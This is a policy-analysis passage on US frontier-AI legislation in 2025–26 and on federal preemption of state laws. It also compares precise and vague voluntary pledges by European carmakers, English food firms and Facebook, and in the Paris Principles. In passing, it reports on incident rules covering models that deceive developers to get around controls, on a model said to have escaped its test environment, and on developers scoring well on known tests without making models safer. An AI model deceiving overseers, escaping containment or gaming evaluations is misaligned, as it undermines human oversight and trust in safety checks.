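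Congress had produced something similar in December 2024, when a bipartisan House task force on AI, co-chaired by the California Republican Jay Obernolte, published its final report. The R Street Institute complained in *AI Policy in Congress Mid-2025* (2025) that the report often "spoke in broad generalities and left important details for later". Obernolte's later bills were much more specific.

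### OpenAI's terms and the June draft

On June 2, 2026, OpenAI published the blueprint that Lehane cited in September. It went much further than the company's 2025 submission. It built on the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, and called for mandatory risk evaluations, yearly outside audits, incident reports, security for model weights and protection for whistleblowers. In return, Congress would override state laws on the same risks. In *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, the blogger thezvi thought this could be the minimum workable deal if the details were good.

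The blueprint says that liability rules "should not provide blanket safe harbors from responsibility". That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's leading role in supporting SB 3444, the Illinois bill that would limit developers' liability for catastrophes. OpenAI could answer that a safe harbor with conditions isn't a blanket one, but a legislator would still want to know which conditions it had in mind for the federal law.

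Two days later Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. Its frontier rules closely followed the state laws. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives were in imminent danger. Large developers would have to publish and follow a safety framework, and a licensed outside organisation would check every six months whether they were complying and whether their safeguards were good enough. The draft set penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day.

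For three years, states could not enforce any law that specifically regulated the development of an AI model. They could still regulate how companies offered and used AI. The Future of Privacy Forum pointed out that many state laws do not clearly separate the two. For instance, a law about chatbots for children might require a company to train or test the model differently before release.

The draft pleased few people at first. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The Institute for Law & AI called the draft the best federal attempt so far but said Congress should not pass it without narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, told the Miami Herald that he shared Trahan's sense of urgency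 but that the draft lacked real consensus. The House majority leader, Republican Steve Scalise, said he would look to the Energy and Commerce Committee for AI legislation.

### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23 with two more Republicans and two more Democrats. Scott Peters of California, one of the four, said comments from researchers, experts and civil society had improved the earlier draft (Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

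The texts partly support Peters. The June draft's list of reportable incidents left out cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls, as the Future of Privacy Forum had noted. The July bill includes them, but state laws already did, so the drafters may have copied the wording from those laws. The revised bill also lets the government halt a model in an emergency, a power missing from the June proposals.

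Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out duties that grow with a developer's size:

- **Every frontier developer** publishes a report on each new model and reports critical safety incidents.
- **Large developers**, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, also publish a safety framework, follow it and pay for a yearly audit.
- **Very large developers**, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, also hire a licensed verifier to judge continuously whether their safeguards are adequate.

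If a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend its development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days, and a renewable final order up to 90. A company that ignored an order could pay $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully broke one could go to prison for up to ten years. OpenAI's blueprint said that the federal testing centre should not approve or block releases. In his September essay, Lehane said he expected OpenAI to support "serious" bills in Congress, but did not say whether it would accept this suspension power.

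The Act also defines how much risk is acceptable, which the EU's code and California's law avoid doing. A model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. An outside verifier would apply this test, so the developer would not decide alone. But the test could be permissive. If a model would bring $500 billion in benefits and had a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion in damage, the expected damage would be $100 billion. The model could therefore pass, although many people would refuse a 1% chance of such a disaster.

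The table compares OpenAI's terms with the main federal texts. The Senate column relies on news reports of an unpublished draft, so the actual text may be more precise.

| Detail | OpenAI's blueprint, June | Great American AI Act draft, June | FRONTIER Act, July | Senate draft, September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it covers | Frontier developers, not defined (½) | Frontier developers with revenue above $50 million (1) | Three sizes of frontier developer (1) | Developers of the most advanced models (½) |
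| What they must do | Evaluations, audits, reports and security (1) | Frameworks, reports and six-monthly audits (1) | Frameworks, reports, audits and verification (1) | A duty of care against catastrophe (½) |
| Above what threshold | "Most capable", but no level (½) | 10²⁶ operations (1) | 10²⁶ operations (1) | Advanced capabilities, but no level (½) |
| Who checks | The federal testing centre and auditors (1) | The same centre and licensed verifiers (1) | The Commerce Department, auditors and verifiers (1) | In dispute (0) |
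| What follows a breach | "Enforceable consequences", no amount (½) | Up to $1 million per violation per day (1) | Up to $1 million a day, or $10 million for defying an order (1) | The government could block a release (½) |
| By what date | Missing (0) | First audit within a year (1) | First framework and audit within a year (1) | Missing (0) |
| Total out of 6 | 3½ | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| State laws overridden | Those on the same frontier risks | Those on model development, for three years | Those on transparency, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risk, with no end date | State AI laws, extent not reported |

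### What the FRONTIER Act would take from the states

Although the FRONTIER Act scores full marks, its preemption clause is less clear than the rest. The clause bars states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in the subjects it covers. Trahan's summary says the clause targets existing laws such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. But a court could read "new" to mean obligations created after the Act, which would leave SB 53 in force.

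In the bill published by the U.S. House of Representatives, the preemption clause also protects anyone who builds or owns an AI model, while the federal duties apply only to developers of models above 10²⁶ operations. If a company trained a small model on dangerous biological data, a state might be unable to require a report on the model's catastrophic risks, and the Act would not require one either. Newsom warned about this kind of model when he vetoed SB 1047. The Commerce Department could not fix the problem by regulation, because the Act lets it raise the threshold but not lower it.

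Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, objected that preemption would begin immediately, even though the market for outside verifiers would take years to develop. It also criticised the lack of an end date. The Act gives large developers up to a year to publish their first framework and hire an auditor.

Suppose a federal law overrides state laws immediately, but its own duties begin only in the second year. If the state laws provide the public with 4 units of benefit a year and the federal duties provide 6, the public loses 4 units in the first year, gains 2 in each of the next two, and breaks even after three years. That delay is acceptable for a law meant to last decades, but much less so to people who expect the greatest danger from AI in the next two or three years. Congress could avoid the loss by keeping each state duty in force until the matching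 federal duty begins.

### The Senate draft

In September 2026 Thune and Cruz were negotiating a separate bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relayed a Reuters report based on Senate aides and others close to the talks. The bill would impose a duty of care on developers, requiring them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block some models it judged unsafe, and the developer could challenge the decision in federal court. The negotiators had not settled how strong this power would be or who would run the safety tests.

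Gold (2026) reports in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that AI companies and advocacy groups were already sending congressional staff comments on the draft, which the public could not read. Companies therefore probably gave much more detailed answers in private than in public, and nobody outside the talks could compare the two.

Gold and Wu (2026) reported in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* that OpenAI was the company most supportive of the talks. Anthropic, Democrats and safety groups were sceptical and feared that the result would let the industry police itself. Supporting talks is a weak commitment because a company can still oppose the bill they produce, so OpenAI's support does not show that it had accepted a power to block models.

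Anthropic had called for federal rules, but its doubts may have delayed the federal bill. Newsquawk, relaying a report by Punchbowl News, said the three senators had been close to proposing a bill when disagreements with Anthropic put the agreement on hold. The delay might have improved the bill, but outsiders cannot judge that without a published draft.

### Money in the elections

Supporters and opponents of state AI laws also spent heavily on politics. According to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*, Forbes described a $150 million lobbying war in late 2025 over states' right to regulate AI. Much of the election money went through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited amounts on campaigns if they do not coordinate with candidates.

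| Group | Main backers | Money reported by early 2026 | Aim and early targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife | $125 million raised in 2025 | A national framework; opposed Alex Bores, sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, in his run for Congress |
| Meta's committees | Meta | About $65 million planned | State candidates friendly to the AI industry, including in Texas and Illinois |
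| Public First Action | Anthropic, among others | $20 million from Anthropic | Candidates who support AI safeguards; an allied super PAC backed Bores |

Leading the Future called for a national framework, but its opposition to Bores suggests that it cared more about stopping strict rules than about who made them. Bores had written the RAISE Act, a state law with a threshold, penalties and reporting duties, and was running for Congress. A group that mainly wanted Congress to adopt such duties could have treated him as an ally. However, Brockman gave his own money to the group, so his donations do not establish OpenAI's position, and OpenAI later said it had supported the RAISE Act.

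Anthropic's spending was fairly consistent with its public opposition to overriding state laws without a strong federal replacement, but the company also had an interest in the outcome. Brad Carson criticised the FRONTIER Act's preemption clause as president of Americans for Responsible Innovation. His objection about timing is sound, but he was not a neutral observer, because he also helps lead Public First.

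### The case for uniform rules

Companies have good arguments for a federal standard. A developer trains a model once and offers it across the country, so the strictest large state can end up setting the rule for people who never voted for its legislators. Federal officials also have classified intelligence about weapons and foreign hackers that state offices would struggle to obtain.

Different state rules also cause practical problems. A developer can meet both California's 15-day deadline for incident reports and New York's 72-hour deadline by reporting within 72 hours, but its staff must still check two definitions of an incident while trying to contain one. An opinion article in Fortune (2026) argued that without a federal framework, "Nobody knows where the lines are drawn". This was less true of frontier safety than of AI in general, since SB 53 had been in force for seven months.

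The cost to small companies is a weaker argument for a federal standard, because most duties in the California and New York frontier laws apply only to developers earning over $500 million a year. The FRONTIER Act would also leave much of the patchwork of state laws in place. States could still regulate chatbots for children, consumer protection and how businesses use AI, so a startup worried about those laws would gain little from the Act.

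The risk that state laws will diverge in the future is a better reason to act. The state frontier laws resemble one another because each legislature borrowed from the others, but the next legislature may not. If ten states adopted ten different audit standards, even a rich developer would spend time on paperwork that it could have spent on safety.

### Whether the call sped up federal law or delayed state law

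By early December 2026, Congress had not passed a law on frontier AI safety. Companies had been asking for a national framework for at least 21 months, and much of the first nine months was spent on attempts to block state laws without replacing them with federal duties. In that period, the companies' call for a single standard probably slowed federal legislation, because it turned the debate towards whether to block state laws, the question that most divided Congress.

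R Street noted that preemption had also helped to defeat a federal privacy law, even though both parties wanted some federal action. A House committee approved a privacy bill by 53 votes to 2 in 2022, but it never reached the floor, partly because California politicians objected that it would override their state's law.

Preemption can also help a federal bill win support. Many Republicans and companies would have little reason to back new duties if companies still had to follow every state law. Preemption let Obernolte and Trahan offer both sides something, and six members from two parties signed on to a precise bill within two months of the first draft. Without preemption, they might have found no Republican sponsors.

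The states probably did more than the companies to bring about that bill. Its frontier duties came largely from laws in California and New York and a bill passed in Illinois. None of these would have existed in that form if the moratorium had succeeded. The timing also fits a second cause, fear of AI. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who sponsored the FRONTIER Act, cited a model that had escaped its developer's test environment that week. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that an Anthropic researcher's resignation and warning about human extinction had largely motivated the Senate talks.

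The call for a single federal standard did not delay state frontier laws much, and California, New York and Illinois all went ahead with theirs. OpenAI began to support such laws after its federal campaign stalled. Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy* called this a "backup strategy" for setting national policy state by state. Lehane (2026) presented it in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* as "reverse federalism", in which states agree on safeguards that Congress can later adopt. OpenAI also endorsed the outside audits in Illinois's bill, which its 2025 submission had not proposed. The threat of preemption may have made some legislators more cautious, though California's example better explains why New York softened its law.

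So the general call mostly failed at both tasks. The moratorium's failure was useful because senators would not remove state laws without something in return, so anyone who still wanted preemption had to describe the federal duties that would replace them. OpenAI went from proposing a voluntary partnership in March 2025 to proposing mandatory evaluations and audits in June 2026. Other causes, including more capable models, also contributed to this change, so it is uncertain how much the moratorium's failure mattered.

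Congress showed little sign of passing a federal standard in 2026. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the eleven AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by mid-September. That week, in *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026), Rep. Lori Trahan urged House leaders to act. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their own bill.

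Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in January 2027 must be reintroduced. Democrats will then control both chambers, and *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Klaassen, Klonick and Smith, 2026) predicts that this could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight but will not end the patchwork of state laws. Lieu had promised a Democratic framework by the end of 2026. Companies that want a single standard will have to persuade a majority that is less willing to override state laws, and will probably have to accept stronger federal duties in return.

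## Vague and precise pledges in other industries

The AI pledges compared so far all date from 2023 or later, and companies and governments have revised or dropped several before anyone could measure their long-term effects. More is known about the results of similar, earlier episodes involving European carmakers, English food and drink companies, and Facebook. A study of an international human rights standard adds a comparison between firm and vague wording that these cases lack, because the standard's drafters worded some provisions firmly and others vaguely almost by accident.

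### The carmakers' promise of 140 grams

In July 1998 the European Automobile Manufacturers' Association (ACEA) promised that by 2008 the average new car its members sold in the EU would emit 140 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre. The market average in 1995 was 186 grams. The pledge, included in the European Commission's *Implementing the Community Strategy to Reduce CO2 Emissions from Cars* (1998), lists the eleven carmakers behind it and the official test they would use. For 2003 it gives only an estimated range of 165 to 170 grams, which was not "a commitment of any sort".

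The target was the result of heavy pressure. Milor (2025), in *Beyond Voluntary*, reconstructed the negotiations from the archives of the French carmaker PSA, which include many of ACEA's internal papers. The European Commission asked for a proposal in 1996, and in 1997 ACEA offered 155 grams by 2005. Officials dismissed this as "business as usual". The offer was also weaker than it looked, because ACEA was still using an old test. A stricter test, in force since that January, gave results about 9% higher, so 155 grams on the old test equalled 169 on the new one.

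Environment ministers then set a deadline of March 1998. On February 18 the Commission showed carmakers its first ideas for a binding law, including financial penalties and trade bans, and indicated that it would not accept a target weaker than 140 grams on the new test. ACEA offered 140 grams less than three weeks later. It had offered a poor target when simply asked for a number, and improved it only when a law looked likely. Carmakers particularly feared the European Parliament, which had called for strict legal limits. Renault warned that Parliament's involvement would make a law "uncontrollable".

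The Commission agreed not to give results for individual companies in its official reports. German makers of large cars had pushed for collective monitoring because they feared being singled out as "black sheep". Under collective monitoring, a carmaker could do little and hope that the others would make up the difference. The World Resources Institute's *Transparency Issues with ACEA Agreement* complained that the public could not see how the costs would be divided among companies.

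New cars in the EU emitted an average of 153.5 grams of CO2 per kilometre in 2008, according to the European Parliament's *Air pollution* (2010). That figure includes cars from Japanese and Korean carmakers, who had promised to meet the same target in 2009, so the average for ACEA's members may have been slightly different. The industry had made about 70% of the promised cut, and the economic crisis may have contributed in the final year.

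Because the promise set a numerical target, nobody could seriously dispute that the industry had missed it, and yearly figures had given plenty of warning. In its report on 2004, the European Commission called the growing gap between the actual and required pace "a cause of concern". In its *Commission Recommendation on the reduction of CO2 emissions from passenger cars* (1999), the Commission had already said that it intended to propose a law if ACEA failed or fell too far behind, unless the causes were outside ACEA's control. In February 2007, almost two years before the deadline, it announced that it would do so, according to a European Parliament summary (2007). ACEA asked to go back to the voluntary agreement or at least delay the law, according to Agence Europe's *Deep concern from industry over impact of future regulation*, but the Commission refused.

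The European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 443/2009* (2009) set an average of 130 grams of CO2 per kilometre for new cars, phased in between 2012 and 2015. It gave each large carmaker its own target, adjusted for the weight of its cars, and required the Commission to publish each company's results. The fines were €5 per car for the first gram above the target, €15 for the second, €25 for the third and €95 for each further gram. A company that sold a million cars in 2015 and exceeded its target by five grams would have owed €235 million.

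The law included the company-level results and penalties that the pledge had lacked. The EU adopted it partly because of the missed target and partly because it had set new climate goals for 2020. The Commission's main stated concern was that cars would not reach a stricter goal of 120 grams by 2012.

The case can't show whether precise wording cut emissions, because no similar group of carmakers made a vague promise over the same period. Fuel prices and taxes might have produced much of the improvement anyway. The pledge may even have slowed progress by forestalling a law, since ACEA described it as a "complete and sufficient substitute" for new regulation of emissions. Binding limits arrived about a decade after the Commission first considered them. A law might not have been possible in 1998, though, because national governments had already rejected two proposals for taxes linked to emissions.

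### England's Responsibility Deal

The British government launched the Public Health Responsibility Deal in England in 2011. Companies and other organisations chose from about forty pledges on food, alcohol, physical activity and health at work, and 776 eventually took part. The health secretary, Andrew Lansley, expected "more progress, more quickly, with less cost than legislation".

Few of the pledges were as exact as the carmakers' target. One exception, reproduced in *Public-private partnerships and the politics of alcohol policy in England*, was that over 80% of alcohol products on shelves would carry three kinds of health information by December 2013. A researcher could check this by counting bottles in shops. The next pledge on the list, to provide "simple and consistent information" in places such as pubs, is much harder to check.

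Knai, Petticrew and colleagues (2018), in *The Public Health Responsibility Deal*, brought together the results of an independent evaluation. They found "few measurable objectives and targets", although they gave no count, and concluded that the Deal had done little for public health. They also estimated how much of what companies reported was new:

| Area | Share of reported actions that the Deal probably prompted |
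|---|---|
| Food | 26% |
| Physical activity | 15% |
| Alcohol | 11% |
| Health at work | 7% |

One business representative told the evaluators that 99% of a long list of pledges would be "what people are doing, anyway". The percentages are rough because the evaluators had to judge motives largely from companies' own documents. For example, *Getting England to be more physically active* (Knai, Petticrew and colleagues, 2015) used the plans and progress reports that participants had published. A company might also have planned a change before 2011 but carried it out sooner because of the Deal. Even so, the estimates would have to be badly wrong to change the overall conclusion.

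Six health organisations, including the British Medical Association and the Royal College of Physicians, joined the early talks on alcohol but refused to sign, partly because nobody had made clear what would happen if companies failed to keep their promises. They raised this before the launch, when the government could still have specified the consequences, but it went ahead without them. Their departure left industry with even more influence. Of the 21 members of the group overseeing the whole Deal in 2013, 16 represented major companies or industry bodies.

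Knai and colleagues described how this dominance sustained itself. Companies shaped the pledges, so the pledges demanded little, which attracted more companies and strengthened industry's position in the Deal. Some food companies told the media they would prefer regulation, because competitors could stay out of the Deal without penalty. That is a believable reason to want a law, and some AI companies may share it.

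More exact pledges would have made the Deal easier to judge but might not have improved anyone's health. Most pledges were about information, which the evaluators considered much less effective than higher prices and limits on marketing. The alcohol label pledge was therefore precise about something that probably mattered little. A precise American pledge had a similar weakness. Sixteen food manufacturers promised to sell one trillion fewer calories a year by 2012 than in 2007, according to *The Effectiveness of Partnerships With Commercial Actors to Improve Food Environments*. That reduction comes to about nine calories a day for each American.

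*Voluntary agreements between government and business* (Bryden et al., 2013) reviewed evaluations of such agreements in many industries to find out when they work. It concluded that they can be effective if properly implemented and monitored, and that some of the best ones penalise companies for not joining or for breaking their commitments. Publicising a company's poor performance can also act as a penalty and push it to comply. The Responsibility Deal had no penalties and little such publicity. The carmakers' pledge was backed by the threat of a law and by yearly public figures that covered only the industry as a whole.

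In the Deal, too, it is impossible to tell how much vague pledges, weak monitoring and industry control each contributed to the poor result, because all three occurred together. The evaluators also had no baseline from before 2011 and no comparable group outside the Deal.

### Facebook's calls for internet regulation

Facebook's position was closer to that of today's AI companies, because it asked for a law. In March 2019 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in *The Washington Post* that governments should make new rules on harmful content, elections, privacy and data portability (people's ability to move their data between services). He suggested that outside bodies could set standards for harmful content and that every major service should report on its removals each quarter. He wanted penalties for privacy failures but gave no amounts.

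In February 2020, Facebook published a longer paper on content rules on the same day that Zuckerberg met Thierry Breton, the EU commissioner for the internal market. Breton told reporters that the proposals were too slow and would require too little of the company.

In March 2021 Zuckerberg made a more specific proposal to a House committee about Section 230, the 1996 US provision that protects internet platforms from most lawsuits over what their users post. He said platforms should keep this protection for certain kinds of unlawful content only if they had "adequate systems" for finding and removing it. Under his proposal, a third party could define "adequate" in proportion to a platform's size, and a platform would not be liable merely because it missed one post. Facebook already had such systems and tens of thousands of people working on safety and security, so the condition would have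 cost it relatively little.

The table scores this proposal alongside the two sets of pledges.

| Detail | Carmakers' pledge, 1998 | Responsibility Deal, 2011 | Facebook's proposal, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it covers | Eleven named carmakers, jointly (1) | Named participants (1) | Internet platforms, with allowance for size (½) |
| What they must do | Cut the average emissions of new cars (1) | About forty pledges, few of them measurable (½) | Have "adequate systems" (½) |
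| Above what threshold | 140 grams per kilometre (1) | Numbers in a few pledges (½) | In proportion to size, but no level (½) |
| Who checks | The Commission and ACEA (1) | Participants report on themselves (0) | A third party, not named (½) |
| What follows a breach | The Commission intends to propose a law (½) | Missing (0) | Loss of legal protection (1) |
| By what date | 2008 (1) | Dates in some pledges (½) | Missing (0) |
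| Total out of 6 | 5½ | 2½ | 3 |

By the end of 2021, Congress had not met Zuckerberg's requests to pass a general privacy law, make Section 230 protection conditional on better systems, or require data portability. It had also not passed the Honest Ads Act, a bill on disclosure of online political advertising, even though Zuckerberg had endorsed that specific bill in April 2018.

Many Democrats thought Facebook removed too little harmful content, while many Republicans thought it removed too much lawful speech. A more exact definition of "adequate systems" would have made that disagreement more obvious without settling it. In 2022 the EU adopted its Digital Services Act, which allows fines of up to 6% of a company's worldwide turnover. Facebook had called for regulation in both the US and Europe, so the different outcomes in the US and the EU probably had more to do with the legislatures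 than with Facebook's wording.

### A human rights standard with firm and vague terms

Negotiators usually save their vaguest language for the most difficult promises. If countries or companies keep firm promises more often than vague ones, the reason may be that the firm ones were easier to keep. In *The Language of Compromise in International Agreements*, Linos and Pegram (2016) found an unusual document that largely avoids this problem.

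The Paris Principles are a non-binding standard from 1991 for national human rights institutions, which are independent public agencies that investigate abuses, advise on laws or handle complaints. Linos and Pegram recorded which of 22 safeguards the institutions of 107 countries had when the institutions were set up. The Principles recommend eight of these safeguards firmly, mostly using the word "shall", including that a constitution or law should establish the institution. They recommend another nine flexibly, in optional, vague or conditional language, including the power to hear individual complaints. The other five, such as protecting the institution's leaders from dismissal without cause, do not appear in the Principles.

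The drafters worked so hastily that their choice of wording was close to arbitrary. Fifty people from 35 countries met in Paris for three days, and few of them represented governments. A working group of four, from Australia, France, Mexico and the Philippines, wrote the text behind the scenes. It appeared on the last day, and the participants adopted it without debate. The drafters made translation errors and knew little about Latin America's human rights ombudsmen, so they tended to recommend features of those offices weakly or leave them out. The UN General Assembly endorsed the text unchanged in 1993, without a vote.

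Linos and Pegram also checked whether the firmly recommended safeguards were simply easier to adopt. Institutions that existed before the meeting had, on average, 63% of the firmly recommended safeguards and 64% of the flexibly recommended ones. The two groups were about equally controversial in Paris, and experts later rated them almost equally difficult to introduce. The experts considered the firm ones somewhat more important, which could explain part of their later success. But they gave these ratings after the Principles had been in use for two decades, so the wording may have influenced their opinions.

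Countries that set up institutions after Paris had a 55% chance of adopting a safeguard missing from the Principles, compared with 74% for a firmly recommended one. These estimates hold other measured differences constant, including how common a safeguard was before Paris. Safeguards recommended in flexible terms were no more likely to be adopted than omitted ones. Firm recommendations had the largest effect in authoritarian countries, where the chance of adoption rose from 42% for an omitted safeguard to 81% for a firmly recommended one. In democracies it rose from 60% to 73%.

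A second comparison, between institutions founded before and after the meeting, suggests that flexible wording may even have done harm.

| Countries and wording | Chance of having a safeguard, before Paris | After Paris |
|---|---|---|
| Democracies, firm | 65% | 76% |
| Democracies, flexible | 65% | 64% |
| Authoritarian countries, firm | 65% | 81% |
| Authoritarian countries, flexible | 64% | 44% |

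Linos and Pegram suggest that authoritarian governments wanted credit for meeting the standard but feared a powerful watchdog. They could adopt the firm terms, which outsiders would notice, and adopt fewer of the flexible ones. This evidence is more tentative because different countries founded institutions in the two periods, although the two groups had similar wealth, levels of democracy and human rights records on average.

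Chile's debate over creating its institution in 2009 shows how the wording could matter. A minister argued that the Principles did not make the power to receive individual complaints indispensable. The new body did not get that power, even though a UN representative objected that it would be the only such institution in Latin America without it. Campaigners elsewhere used the firm terms to press governments for stronger institutions. An international network of the institutions gave "A" grades to those that met all the firm recommendations. The grades brought little beyond status and speaking rights at the UN, but they made shortcomings easy to publicise.

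Linos and Pegram's study isolates the effect of wording better than any other evidence on vague and precise commitments. They checked for the same kind of concrete feature whether a recommendation was firm or flexible, so vague wording did not make a good score easier to get. The White House's 2023 AI pledges were not scored this way.

The study covers only one agreement, and it measures institutions' formal design, not whether they reduced abuses. Firm wording may also discourage some participants. Linos and Pegram found tentative signs that China, Iran and Pakistan might have created institutions sooner under a more flexible standard.

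### How AI differs

Regulators could measure every new car's carbon dioxide emissions in grams per kilometre on the same official test. AI has no agreed measure of danger, because developers choose their own tests and the scores don't translate directly into a probability of disaster. A pledge to keep AI risk below a specific number would therefore be much harder to check than the carmakers' promise, even though it would sound as exact.

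Even a target in grams per kilometre was only as good as the test used to measure it. ACEA based its 1997 offer on an outdated test, and the 2009 regulation required a review to make the test better reflect real driving. Volkswagen later admitted to fitting diesel cars with software that recognised official tests for another kind of pollution and cut emissions during them. AI developers have at least as much room to do well on a known test without making the product safer, and they replace their products much faster than carmakers do.

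The binding law came almost eleven years after the carmakers' pledge. The missed target led to extra emissions in the meantime, but the EU could still tighten the rules for later cars. If an AI company misjudges a model that can help cause a catastrophe, governments may have no chance to learn from the failure and legislate afterwards. They therefore have less reason to accept a precise promise on the grounds that they can act once a company breaks it.

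The governments that would have to follow the wording chosen in Paris mostly did not choose it themselves. AI companies choose much of their own wording, so a company may keep its precise promises because it made only the easy ones precise.

The Paris result probably applies better to some AI promises than to others. Whether a company has an outside auditor, protects whistleblowers or publishes a report before release is a yes-or-no question, like whether a human rights institution can investigate on its own initiative. Firm wording could plausibly change what companies do on these points, especially if someone publishes each company's results. There is much less reason to expect this for a promise to stop when a model becomes too dangerous, because outsiders first need a way to tell when that has happened.
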